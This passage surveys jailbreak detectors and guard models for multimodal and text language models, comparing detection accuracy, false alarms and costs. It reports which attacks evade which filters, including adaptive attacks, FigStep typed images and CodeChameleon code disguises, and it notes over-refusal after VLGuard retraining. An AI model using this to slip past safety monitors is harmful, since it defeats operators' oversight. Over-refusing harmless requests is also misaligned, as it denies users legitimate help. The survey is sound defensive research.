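LoD ranked the attacks almost perfectly, and it did equally well on the other two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. Each of the other detectors did much worse on at least one attack.

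The near-perfect scores depended partly on the easy benign inputs. On LLaVA-1.6, no benign input from SEED-Bench had a reconstruction error above 0.24, while errors for the MML attack were between 0.44 and 0.54. When the benign inputs came from MM-Vet2, their errors reached 0.75, and LoD's average AUROC fell from 0.9999 to 0.98. The revised study, which used MM-Vet2 and added a sixth attack, reports average AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 across the three models.

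That small drop in AUROC comes with a much larger drop in detection at strict thresholds. At an FPR of 1%, LoD flagged on average 49% of attacks on LLaVA-1.6, 72% on CogVLM and 76% on Qwen2.5-VL, but no MML attacks on any of them. The errors for MML fall in a narrow range, so a threshold just above that range misses them all. Few benign inputs have errors that high, so the AUROC for MML is still 0.96 on LLaVA-1.6, but apparently more than 1% of them do. In one example from the revised study, a harmless request to write code for a figure scored higher than an MML attack.

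### An AUROC far below 0.5

Liang and colleagues also tested an adapted version of GradSafe, which uses logistic regression, trained here on ToxicChat, to weight the similarities in the selected slices instead of averaging them. On LLaVA-1.6, they report an AUROC of 0.0563 for this version on UMK, compared with 1.0 for LoD.

An AUROC of 0.0563 means that a random attack scored higher than a random benign input only about 6% of the time. Random scores would give 0.5, so the detector performs worse than chance in practice. Its scores do contain information about UMK, but they rank the inputs almost exactly backwards. A threshold that passes most benign inputs would also pass nearly every attack, and one low enough to catch the attacks would flag almost all benign inputs.

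Reversing GradSafe's score would raise its AUROC on UMK to 0.94, but the operator would have to know that the attack was UMK. On MML, the same table gives GradSafe an AUROC of 1.0, which reversing the score would reduce to 0. Averaging over attacks hides such failures. GradSafe's average of 0.73 suggests a mediocre detector, although it detects MML perfectly and usually scores UMK attacks as safer than benign inputs.

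The figure of 0.0563 may not belong to the adapted version. All five values reported for that version on LLaVA-1.6 are identical to those of the original GradSafe, although the values for the other two models differ, so someone may have copied the row by mistake. On those two models, the adapted version did well on UMK, with AUROCs of 0.978 and 0.963, but badly on JOOD, with 0.357 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.544 on CogVLM. Even without the 0.0563 figure, the results show that training on one collection of prompts doesn't guarantee good results on new attacks.

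### Access and running cost

The detectors differ in how much access to the target model they need and in how long they take:

| Detector | Access to the target model | Examples needed in advance | Work for each input | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Answers only | Attacks and benign inputs, to choose alterations and thresholds | Eight complete answers | 15.2–21.2 |
| GradSafe | Parameters and gradients | Two harmful and two harmless prompts | One forward and one backward pass | 0.85–1.08 |
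| HiddenDetect | Hidden states | Six unsafe inputs, including jailbreaks, and six safe ones | One forward pass | 0.39–0.86 |
| NEARSIDE | Hidden state at the last layer | 500 pairs of attacked and clean inputs | One forward pass | 0.14 |
| MTK | Hidden states at all layers | 300 benign and 300 harmful image–text pairs | One forward pass and a comparison with the bank | – |
| LoD | Hidden states | 200 pairs of harmless and harmful inputs, and 400 safe inputs | One forward pass | 0.25–0.62 |

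A forward pass runs the input through the layers once, before the model writes anything. A backward pass then computes the gradients. Liang and colleagues timed JailGuard, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and LoD on the same three multimodal models. Huang and colleagues timed NEARSIDE separately on LLaVA, so its time is only roughly comparable.

Of the six detectors, only JailGuard would work for a company that rents a model and cannot see its internal states, but it takes about 34 to 61 times as long as LoD, depending on the model. Halving the number of copies to four would save about half of that time, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy did not drop much. The other five detectors suit a company that runs the model itself. Most of their computation is a forward pass that the model has to make anyway, although GradSafe's gradients take a lot of memory. Liang and colleagues needed four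 graphics processors to run GradSafe on Qwen2.5-VL, while the other detectors needed one.

A detector that reads hidden states is also tied to one model. An operator who switches models has to choose HiddenDetect's layers again, rebuild MTK's bank of hidden states or retrain LoD. Retraining LoD takes about 14 seconds once the hidden states are available.

### Attackers who know about the detector

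In most of these tests, the attackers did not adapt their attacks to the detector. Huang and colleagues optimised their noisy images against the target models alone, and both versions of the LoD study name attacks on the hidden states as an untested risk. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that JailGuard is hard for attackers to prepare for because it alters text at random places. This argument is weaker for attacks that survive such alterations without preparation, as a clearly typed instruction may.

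The MTK paper tested GradSafe, HiddenDetect and MTK against adaptive attackers with full knowledge of the target model and of the detector. The tests used two text-only models, Llama-2 and Vicuna. Thresholds were set for an FPR of about 5% on ordinary prompts. The share of attempts that both jailbreak the model and escape detection is

$$\text{evasion rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times (1 - \text{TPR}).$$

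| Detector | TPR, Llama-2 | TPR, Vicuna | Evasion rate, Llama-2 | Evasion rate, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

When the same type of attack was not designed to evade the detectors, HiddenDetect flagged 83% of attempts, GradSafe 71% and MTK 95%. Attackers who knew about the detector could therefore make HiddenDetect and GradSafe almost useless, much as they had with early detectors for image classifiers. MTK lost far less of its effectiveness. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks with a range of settings on Llama-2, and the evasion rate never exceeded 19%.

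MTK's designers attribute this to the stability of a prompt's neighbourhood as it passes through the layers. But MTK's ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't optimise against them directly and has to use an approximation. This makes the usual method of attack less effective, but it doesn't show that evasive prompts are rare. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector also failed to get most images past it, before they found a better one. MTK's designers accept that stronger attacks may appear.

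None of these adaptive tests used images, which attackers can optimise more easily than text. The results for text-only models may therefore overstate how well MTK would hold up on a multimodal model.

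## Detectors trained on ordinary image–text pairs

A detector can also work without the target model, by learning what ordinary requests look like and flagging inputs that differ from them. It needs no labelled attacks for training and may catch new kinds of attack. LoD, from Liang and colleagues, only partly fits this approach, since it needs the target model's internal states and some harmful requests for training.

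In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the case for this approach in text-only models. Attackers keep inventing new kinds of prompt, so a filter trained on known attacks always lags behind. The researchers argue that legitimate requests cluster in a fairly compact region of embedding space, and that a prompt has to leave that region to exploit a model's weaknesses. Their detector, T3, learns the region from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags prompts outside it.

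### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The argument's weak point is that harmful requests can be worded ordinarily and harmless ones can be strange. T3's results suggest that this can matter a lot. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful inputs, one version of T3 wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts when the harmful inputs came from OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts. It wrongly flagged 17% for AdvBench, 59% for HarmBench and 88% for XSTest, where the AUROC was only 0.58.

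Social-media posts differ from chatbot requests in more than their offensiveness, so T3 may partly have learned to recognise the type of text. On XSTest, where the unsafe prompts are short questions that look much like the safe ones, T3 did little better than chance.

### JailDAM's memory of unsafe concepts

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, built a detector for multimodal models that looks for departures in one particular respect, namely how an input relates to a list of unsafe concepts. Its training includes no harmful inputs, although the list is itself a description of harm. The detector works as follows:

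1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns a content policy into about 40 short concepts for each category of harm. For privacy, they include "tracking pixels" and "data breaches".
2. CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, converts the concepts into a memory bank $P$. It also converts the user's text and image into embeddings.
3. The detector measures how strongly the text and the image each match every concept in the memory.
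4. An autoencoder, trained only on safe inputs, tries to rebuild this pattern of matches. The detector flags the input if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.
5. Some inputs also cause the detector to replace a concept in the memory.

The matches in step 3 are attention scores. For an embedding $E$ with $d$ numbers,

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{E P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The softmax function turns the raw similarities into positive shares that add up to 1, so a share of 0.7 for one concept means the input matches it far better than the others. The detector joins the shares for the text and the image into one list. Its score is the squared difference between this list and the autoencoder's reconstruction.

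The updates in step 5 are meant to help with new attacks after deployment. When the largest share exceeds a set value, the detector removes the concept it has used least and stores a residual in its place:

$$R = E - \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i P_i .$$

Here $P_1, \dots, P_K$ are the concepts closest to the input and $w_i$ are weights based on their similarity to it. The residual is whatever part of the input these concepts do not account for. (The caption to the paper's overview diagram gives the opposite trigger, a low similarity to the memory.)

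Updates raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.904 to 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.838 to 0.945 on FigStep, and from 0.853 to 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K, a collection of 28,000 jailbreaks in text and images. The paper's main comparison gives higher figures for FigStep (0.961) and JailBreakV-28K (0.947), without explaining the difference.

Nobody checks whether an input that triggers an update is harmful. In the tests, 528 of the 746 inputs were attacks, so most updates probably stored something useful. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, harmless questions on sensitive subjects might gradually fill the memory instead.

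### JailDAM on unfamiliar harmless inputs

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, tested whether JailDAM mistakes unfamiliar inputs for harmful ones. JailDAM's AUROC was 0.913 in a set-up like the original. When they added harmless inputs from datasets that JailDAM had not trained on, such as questions about medical images, the AUROC fell to 0.706. The detector still caught 95% of attacks, but the share of flagged inputs that were attacks dropped from 95% to 57%.

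They also found that the original test was easy. A simple Mahalanobis detector, fitted only to benign inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.977 on it with embeddings from FLAVA, a general image–text encoder, and 0.994 with hidden states from LLaVA. JailDAM's developers had reported 0.955. The attacks in this test evidently differ from the benign inputs in ways that even a basic distance measure can detect.

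Hua and colleagues propose bringing harmful examples back into training. One of their detectors, KCD, subtracts an input's distance to its 50th-nearest malicious example from its distance to its 50th-nearest benign one. Suppose a medical scan and an attack both lie 0.9 from the benign examples. A detector that measures only distance to benign examples cannot separate them. But if the scan lies 1.0 from the malicious examples and the attack only 0.3, KCD scores the scan −0.1 and the attack 0.6.

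On a harder benchmark that included a type of attack absent from training, KCD flagged 94% of attacks on LLaVA at an FPR of 10%, while JailDAM flagged 71% at an FPR of 27%. Adding a second autoencoder trained on malicious inputs raised JailDAM's detection rate to 93%, but its FPR was still 24%. KCD failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation until its training data included five to ten examples of them. Detectors of this type therefore lose some of the original idea's advantage, which was that it did not depend on known attacks.

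### SelfGuard's altered pairs

Jing and colleagues' detector, SelfGuard, creates substitutes for attacks by altering 239 harmless image–text pairs so that each breaks a pattern that ordinary pairs follow. Like JailDAM, it works from CLIP embeddings without using the target model.

Some altered pairs no longer match. SelfGuard gives half of these images a question that belongs to another image. For a quarter, a language model replaces the main things named in the question with others that don't fit the picture, and for the rest a black area covers half of the image. A small classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the image and text are mismatched, and training minimises

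$$L_{bc} = -\left[ y \ln p + (1-y) \ln(1-p) \right],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a mismatched pair and 0 for an original. If a pair is mismatched, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.2 costs 1.61.

Other pairs contain a harmful concept. SelfGuard picks one from a memory covering 13 categories of harm, inserts a description of it into the question and draws a matching phrase on the image. It computes attention shares $z$ as JailDAM does, and an autoencoder rebuilds them as $\hat{z}$. The loss has three terms, each added up over the text and the image:

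$$L_{rec} = \lambda_0 \|\hat{z} - z\|^2 + \lambda_1 \text{KL}(\hat{z} \,\|\, \text{uniform}) + \lambda_2 L_{tox}.$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to push the rebuilt shares of harmless inputs towards equal attention to every concept, so an input that concentrates on one concept should be rebuilt poorly. $L_{tox}$ trains a classifier to identify the concept that SelfGuard inserted.

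The remaining pairs imitate manipulative formats. SelfGuard adds a role-play instruction to the question and draws an irrelevant phrase, such as "cute puppy", on the image. It also makes harmless variants by cropping images and rewording questions, so that it doesn't learn to penalise every change of format. If $s^+$ is an original pair's similarity to a harmless variant and $s^-$ its similarity to a manipulated one, the loss is

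$$L_{cl} = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}} .$$

Training minimises $\alpha L_{bc} + \beta L_{cl} + L_{rec}$ and adjusts the weights along with the rest of the detector.

### One pair through the score

For a new input, SelfGuard adds up three deviation scores:

$$E = \alpha S_{bc} + \beta S_{cl} + \gamma S_{rec}.$$

$S_{bc}$ is the estimated probability of a mismatch, $S_{cl}$ is the same expression as $L_{cl}$, and $S_{rec}$ is the autoencoder's squared error for the image and the text together. The weight $\gamma$ is the average of the three $\lambda$ values. The paper does not specify which variants supply $s^+$ and $s^-$ for a new input.

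In an invented example, a user types a harmful request in an image and adds the text "Answer the question in the image". Suppose all the weights are 0.5, the memory holds four concepts and the threshold is 0.45. The classifier puts the probability of a mismatch at 0.60. The pair has a similarity of 0.60 to harmless variants and 0.90 to manipulated ones, so

$$S_{cl} = -\ln \frac{e^{0.60}}{e^{0.60} + e^{0.90}} = 0.85 .$$

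The image's attention shares are (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), and the autoencoder returns (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20). The squared error is 0.16 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.215. The bland text matches all four concepts equally and rebuilds exactly, so it adds nothing. This table compares the result with that for a photograph of a dog and a question about its breed:

| Part of the score | Dog and question | Typed harmful request |
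|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, $S_{bc}$ | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Format, $S_{cl}$ | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Harmful concepts, $S_{rec}$ | 0.003 | 0.215 |
| Weighted total, $E$ | 0.32 | 0.83 |

SelfGuard flags the typed request and passes the question about the dog. If one of its three scores for the request had been lower, the other two might still have put the request over the threshold.

### Comparison with other detectors

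Jing and colleagues compared SelfGuard with earlier detectors on three collections of attacks, using benign inputs from MM-Vet. The values below are for the version of each detector with the higher overall AUROC. LlavaGuard and VLGuard are models trained on labelled safety examples.

| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.803 |
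| VLGuard | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| GradSafe | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| SelfGuard | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |

Every figure except SelfGuard's matches the JailDAM paper to the fourth decimal place, so Jing and colleagues appear to have copied them, and the table does not independently confirm JailDAM's results. SelfGuard's overall AUROC is slightly lower than each of its three separate values. That can't happen when one detector is tested with the same benign inputs throughout, because the overall figure is then a weighted average of the other three. Separate training runs might explain it. In any case, the 0.02 gap between SelfGuard and JailDAM is small for a test on which Hua and colleagues' simple Mahalanobis detector also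 scored 0.977.

Jing and colleagues' ablation, which removed parts of SelfGuard, gives better evidence that the design works. The mismatch task alone had AUROCs of 0.875 to 0.916 across the three collections. The harmful-concept task did best on MM-SafetyBench, at 0.914, but fell to 0.782 on JailBreakV-28K. The format task ranged from 0.791 to 0.854. Every pair of tasks did worse than all three together, and the best pair, mismatch and harmful concepts, reached 0.921 to 0.945. The memory also needs to be broad, since the harmful-concept task's AUROC on MM-SafetyBench was 0.736 when the memory held only one category of harm.

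SelfGuard adds a warning to suspicious prompts before passing them to the target model. The model is instructed to judge the request for itself if the score is moderately high, and to refuse if it is very high. With SelfGuard, LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.6% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, up from 28.4%, and refused none of the harmless inputs in the test.

### Newer attacks and harmful combinations

SelfGuard did well on attacks from more recent collections, including three sets from MMJ-Bench and two from Ideator, which uses multimodal models to generate jailbreaks. For each set, Jing and colleagues used 200 attacks and 200 benign inputs from MM-Vet. They also tested SIUO, a collection in which the image and the text are each safe but their combination is not. These are the AUROC values:

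| Attacks | HiddenDetect (7B) | JailDAM | SelfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMJ-Bench, FigStep | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.984 |
| MMJ-Bench, HADES | 0.954 | 0.920 | 0.984 |
| MMJ-Bench, QR | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.974 |
| Ideator, base | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.963 |
| Ideator, challenge | 0.727 | 0.888 | 0.986 |
| SIUO | 0.657 | 0.585 | 0.854 |

JailDAM's result on SIUO is close to chance, as expected, because it matches the image and the text separately against harmful concepts. SelfGuard scores much higher, at 0.854, but it is hard to say why, because its mismatch task trains it to detect questions that are unrelated to the image, and a question about how to serve the spoiled food in a photograph is clearly related to the photograph.

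SelfGuard may instead be detecting differences in subject or style between SIUO and the benign inputs. The paper does not say where the benign inputs for this test came from. A stricter test would pair the same photographs with harmless questions and the same questions with harmless photographs, so that only the combination differed.

### False alarms

To measure false alarms on atypical but harmless inputs, Jing and colleagues rewrote MM-Vet questions with instruction-style templates, made them longer or turned them into complex questions with several steps of reasoning. They mixed the results with attacks from JailBreakV-28K:

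| Detector | Attacks flagged (TPR) | Harmless inputs flagged (FPR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard (7B) | 98.2% | 39.9% | 79.1% |
| VLGuard (13B) | 98.2% | 39.4% | 79.4% |
| HiddenDetect (7B) | 87.2% | 29.8% | 78.7% |
| HiddenDetect (13B) | 89.4% | 26.6% | 81.4% |
| JailDAM | 99.5% | 34.9% | 82.3% |
| SelfGuard | 99.1% | 20.2% | 89.4% |

SelfGuard has the fewest false alarms, but it still flags one in five harmless inputs. If one request in 100 were an attack and the rest were harmless but atypical, fewer than 5% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks.

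Another test used harmless inputs that share particular features with attacks. SelfGuard flagged 3.7% of loosely matched images and questions, 6.9% of role-play requests and 18.4% of questions with alarming words. JailDAM flagged 30.3%, 34.0% and 81.7% of the same groups. Its rate for alarming words is understandable, since these words closely resemble the concepts in its memory even in innocent questions.

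SelfGuard also performed fairly well when the benign dataset changed between training and testing. When it was trained on MM-Vet, its AUROC on JailBreakV-28K was 0.972 with benign test inputs from SEED-Bench, compared with 0.977 with benign test inputs from MM-Vet. When it was trained on SEED-Bench and the benign test inputs came from MM-Vet, its AUROC was 0.940. Jing and colleagues did not try adding medical images, which would be a bigger change.

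An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but SelfGuard then misses many more attacks. The precision and recall that Jing and colleagues report at different thresholds would be consistent with a test of 218 attacks and 218 harmless pairs, since they match whole numbers of inputs. If so, raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 lowers the FPR from 5.5% to 0.9%, but also lowers the share of attacks flagged from 92% to 69%. Jing and colleagues chose the threshold using 60 labelled harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench and 60 benign ones, so the claim to need no harmful examples applies only to training.

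### Harmless text drawn in images

Most photographs in MM-Vet do not look like FigStep's images of text, so a detector could score highly on FigStep by flagging any picture of a sentence. To test for this, Jing and colleagues rendered 250 harmless XSTest prompts as FigStep-style images and paired each with the typed instruction "Answer the question in the image". They varied the fonts, sizes and colours in these images and in 250 FigStep attacks, covered parts of the text in both groups, and then compared the two.

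| Detector | AUROC, benign inputs from MM-Vet | AUROC, harmless text drawn in images |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect (7B) | 0.810 | 0.170 |
| HiddenDetect (13B) | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |

With this control, both groups contain drawn text and unusual lettering, so SelfGuard cannot simply be reacting to those features. JailDAM, by contrast, could barely tell harmful sentences from harmless ones, and HiddenDetect on the smaller model usually scored the harmless ones higher.

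SelfGuard's near-perfect result does not establish that it responds to the meaning of the sentences, because the paper does not report whether the harmful and harmless images came with the same typed instruction. If the instructions differed, SelfGuard could have separated the groups by the typed text alone. The result is also a little surprising because many of XSTest's harmless prompts contain alarming words, which caused far more false alarms for SelfGuard than for the other features tested. Repeating the control with identical typed instructions would show whether the result depended on differences in the typed text.

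### Attackers who know about SelfGuard

Jing and colleagues left fully adaptive attacks, which adjust the image and text together to evade the detector, for future work. They did test optimised noise, where SelfGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.999, but the attacker had designed that noise to fool the target models without trying to evade SelfGuard. SelfGuard's scores depend on CLIP, which anyone can download and study, and this would help an attacker who wanted to evade it.

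## Guard models that judge the content of images and text

A guard model is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and judges whether it breaks a written policy. Detectors such as T3 flag unusual content, whereas a guard can in principle flag a harmful request in ordinary wording and pass a strange but harmless one.

### What a guard model reads and returns

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, write a multimodal guard as a function of an image $I$ and a text $T$:

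$$G(I, T) = (y, c).$$

The verdict $y$ is "safe" or "unsafe", and $c$ is the category of harm if the verdict is "unsafe". The service passes safe requests to the target model and rejects unsafe ones. Many guards are language models that write their verdict as text. For example, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision might answer "unsafe, S1: Violent Crimes". The categories come from a policy that the guard typically receives in its prompt along with the request, so an operator can adapt the rules to a particular service. To get a score instead of a verdict, the operator can use the probability that the guard assigns to the word "unsafe".

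Developers train guards on examples labelled safe or unsafe, and the labels have to follow the policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this for a classifier that screens requests to its Claude Fable 5 language model. Staff took advice from experts inside and outside the company to rewrite a "constitution", a set of rules about which biology content to block and which to allow. They then prepared new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier.

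A guard model that judges content does not need information about how someone made an input. It checks typed instructions, generated scenes and untouched photographs in the same way, by judging whether answering would break the policy. It needs no clean original or sample of normal images for comparison. But it has to interpret the content correctly, and its policy has to cover the harm. A guard may be unable to recognise optimised noise as harmful, but it could recognise the harm in the resulting answer, which is one reason to check answers as well as requests.

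### When neither part is harmful alone

Suppose a user sends a photograph of the locked drugs cabinet in a pharmacy and asks, "How do I open this without the code?" The photograph is harmless, and so is the question when it concerns the user's own suitcase. This invented table gives the right verdict for four combinations:

| Question | Photograph of a suitcase | Photograph of the drugs cabinet |
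|---|---|---|
| "What is this used for?" | Safe | Safe |
| "How do I open this without the code?" | Safe | Unsafe |

A guard that reads only the text has to treat both pairs in the second row alike, so it either misses the dangerous pair or also flags the harmless one with the suitcase. A guard that reads only the image has the same problem with the second column. An operator who runs both guards to catch the dangerous pair, and rejects whatever either one flags, also rejects two of the three harmless pairs. Rejecting only what both guards flag would work for these four pairs, but it would let through an openly harmful request sent with a picture of a suitcase.

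Test sets can overlook such cases. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) sort inputs by whether the text and the image are each safe. They rank harmful text with a safe image as worse than safe text with a harmful image, and two harmful parts as worst. They count any pair of safe text and a safe image as benign, so their scheme has no correct category for the drugs cabinet example.

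A guard that receives both parts may still judge mainly by one of them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, looked for signs of this inside LlavaGuard, an open guard model that reads images. They took its internal state for a full pair ($h_o$), for the image alone ($h_v$) and for the text alone ($h_t$), and computed

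$$r = h_o - h_v - h_t + \mu_{\text{ben}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{ben}}$ is the average state for benign pairs. If the model simply added up separate contributions from the image and the text, $r$ would be about the same for every pair. Differences in $r$ therefore reflect the combination.

Park and colleagues then trained small classifiers to recognise harm that arises only from the combination of image and text. A classifier that used LlavaGuard's ordinary internal states gave such harm an average probability of 0.87 even when the image was missing, so it relied mostly on the wording. Its accuracy was 91% on a random split but 33% on held-out groups of examples, which is about chance for three classes. A classifier that used $r$ instead was 98% accurate on both, and the average probability it gave such harm fell from 0.86 to 0.02 when the image was missing.

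Part of that fall is probably due to the definition of $r$, which subtracts what the text contributes alone. But removing the image doesn't always lower the figure. For Qwen3.5, a general-purpose multimodal model, it was 0.69 with the image and 0.72 without it. LlavaGuard's internal states do seem to contain information about the combination of image and text, but these tests don't measure how often its verdicts on such pairs are right.

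### Separate guards and VLGuard

Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard both return a verdict and a category of harm, and operators can adapt the categories. ShieldVLM is another guard model, aimed particularly at harm that appears only when image and text are combined. Because all three are separate from the target model, operators can add, replace or update them without changing it.

Despite its name, VLGuard is a dataset of safety examples for retraining the target model itself to refuse harmful requests more often, rather than a separate guard model. It pairs each safe image with both a harmless instruction and a harmful one, which should stop the model from learning to judge by the image alone. The retrained model gives no separate score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust if the model refuses too much.

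Guo and colleagues collected the published results for VLGuard and then measured how often the retrained models refused to describe harmless images:

| Target model | Attack success on FigStep | Attack success with a safe image and harmful text | Refusals to describe harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 90.4% → 0% | 87.5% → 0.9% | Up 79 percentage points |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 92.9% → 0% | 80.7% → 0.9% | Up 56 percentage points |

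The near-perfect protection came with a loss of usefulness that would be unacceptable in most services. Refusals of harmless questions from a different collection also rose, by 26 points on the smaller model and 16 on the larger.

The original tests may also overstate the protection, because they counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained a standard refusal phrase. When Guo and colleagues told three unprotected models to add "I'm sorry" after answering, the measured attack success on FigStep fell from between 46% and 66% to about zero, although the instruction does not stop a model from giving harmful content first.

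### A text-only detector in front of the model

Guo and colleagues proposed using a text-only language model as the detector. Recent text-only models had fairly strong safety training, and most of the available test sets put harmful instructions in the text. The researchers also found that the internal states of text-only models clearly separated safe instructions from unsafe ones. Multimodal models built on them largely kept this separation when the input was only text, but it became much weaker when the input included an image.

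In their design, the text-only model reads the typed instruction first. If it refuses, the service rejects the request. Otherwise the instruction and image go to the multimodal model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each detector failed to refuse:

| Detector | VLSafe | FigStep | FigStep, with the type of harm named | MM-SafetyBench, typed images | The same, with a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
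| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 26.2% | 7.6% | 77.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2% | 35.2% | 2.8% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 66.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.3% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 56.3% | 56.7% |

The detectors did best on VLSafe, where the harmful request is in the text and the image is an ordinary photograph. They missed most of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, where a detector must understand the image and the text together. Guo and colleagues therefore had a multimodal model describe each image and gave the caption to the detector. The captions halved the smaller Llama model's misses, probably because they repeated words written in the image, but hardly helped the larger one. Qwen2.5's results are harder to interpret because it often refused in words the scoring did not recognise.

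The FigStep figures probably overstate how well a text-only detector would work in practice. The lowest figures come from a version whose prompt included a warning about a particular type of harm, such as illegal activities, and an operator wouldn't know the type in advance. More importantly, the typed part of a FigStep attack does not state the harmful request, yet Guo and colleagues class both the text and the image as unsafe. Their detector may have received the request itself as text, but a real attacker would put it only in the image.

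On LLaVA-1.5, the combined system struck a better balance than VLGuard or AdaShield's protective prompt between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But Guo and colleagues present this mainly as a sign that the benchmarks are easy, not as an improved defence.

### Text filters on 417 harmful prompts

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested how well detectors judge text, using text-only models. They merged five collections of harmful prompts, removed near-duplicates and kept 417. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which makes false alarms more likely than with everyday questions. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with one to explain how bomb technology has changed over recent decades.

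The first two columns of figures are for these prompts without disguise. The last two are for prompts disguised by two jailbreak methods and aimed at Mistral 7B. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and CodeChameleon presents it as a programming task.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged (TPR) | Harmless prompts flagged (FPR) | PAIR prompts flagged | CodeChameleon prompts flagged |
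|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 73% | 3% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 87% | 43% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 28% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 91% | 0% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 73% | 99% |

Llama Guard had the best balance on undisguised prompts, but it missed more than half of the CodeChameleon prompts. GradSafe missed all of them. When Llama Guard checked the model's answer as well as the prompt, it flagged at least one of the two in 80% of the CodeChameleon cases.

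Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. PromptGuard alone would make this true, because it flagged everything, including all 417 harmless prompts. The results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, support the claim much better. When o3 checked both prompts and answers, it missed no more than 9% of the prompts from any attack and wrongly flagged 14% of the difficult harmless prompts. It took about 7 seconds and cost about one US cent per request, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

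### How much of the refusing the guard does

A service with a guard can refuse a request in two ways. The guard may block it, or the target model may refuse by itself. Published tests usually report only the combined result. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When their guards blocked a request, a fixed message replaced the model's answer, so the researchers could count exact copies of that message as blocks by the guard. A language model then identified refusals among the remaining answers. With $B$ blocks by the guard and $M$ refusals by the model,

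$$\text{guard's share} = \frac{B}{B + M}.$$

In one test, each of 100 harmful requests was sent both as ordinary text without an image and as clearly legible text in an image. The typed text sent with the image was always "Answer the question shown in the image."

| Guard | What it reads | Blocked as text (of 100) | Blocked as an image (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 0 |
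| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

The text-only guards never received the image, so they gave the same verdict whatever it contained. In image form, they blocked none of 100 ordinary harmless requests and none of 100 harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. In text form, WildGuard blocked 13% of the ordinary requests and 78% of those resembling harmful ones, while Llama Guard blocked 1% and 10%.

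The text-only guards' lack of protection against requests in image form was hard to see when the target model refused most of them anyway. InternVL3 8B refused or had its answer blocked in 100 of 100 cases behind the multimodal guard and in 91 of 100 behind a text-only guard. The multimodal guard was responsible for 99 of the 100 refusals, but the model itself made all 91 behind the text-only guard. The difference was clearer with Pixtral 12B, which refuses fewer requests. Attacks in image form succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% to 61% with the text-only guards and 2% with the multimodal one.

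Guards that read images can also err by flagging safe ones. Shi and colleagues made four such guards do this, with a success rate of up to 84%.

### When the test gives the guard too much

The guard's share of the requests stopped also depends on what text the researchers let the guard read. Zhang, Guan and colleagues disguised harmful requests as programming tasks or formal logic and tested WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and Pixtral. When the guard read the disguised text, as it would in a real service, it blocked 28 to 30 requests out of 100, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The guard's share ranged from 41% to 45% across the four combinations of model and disguise.

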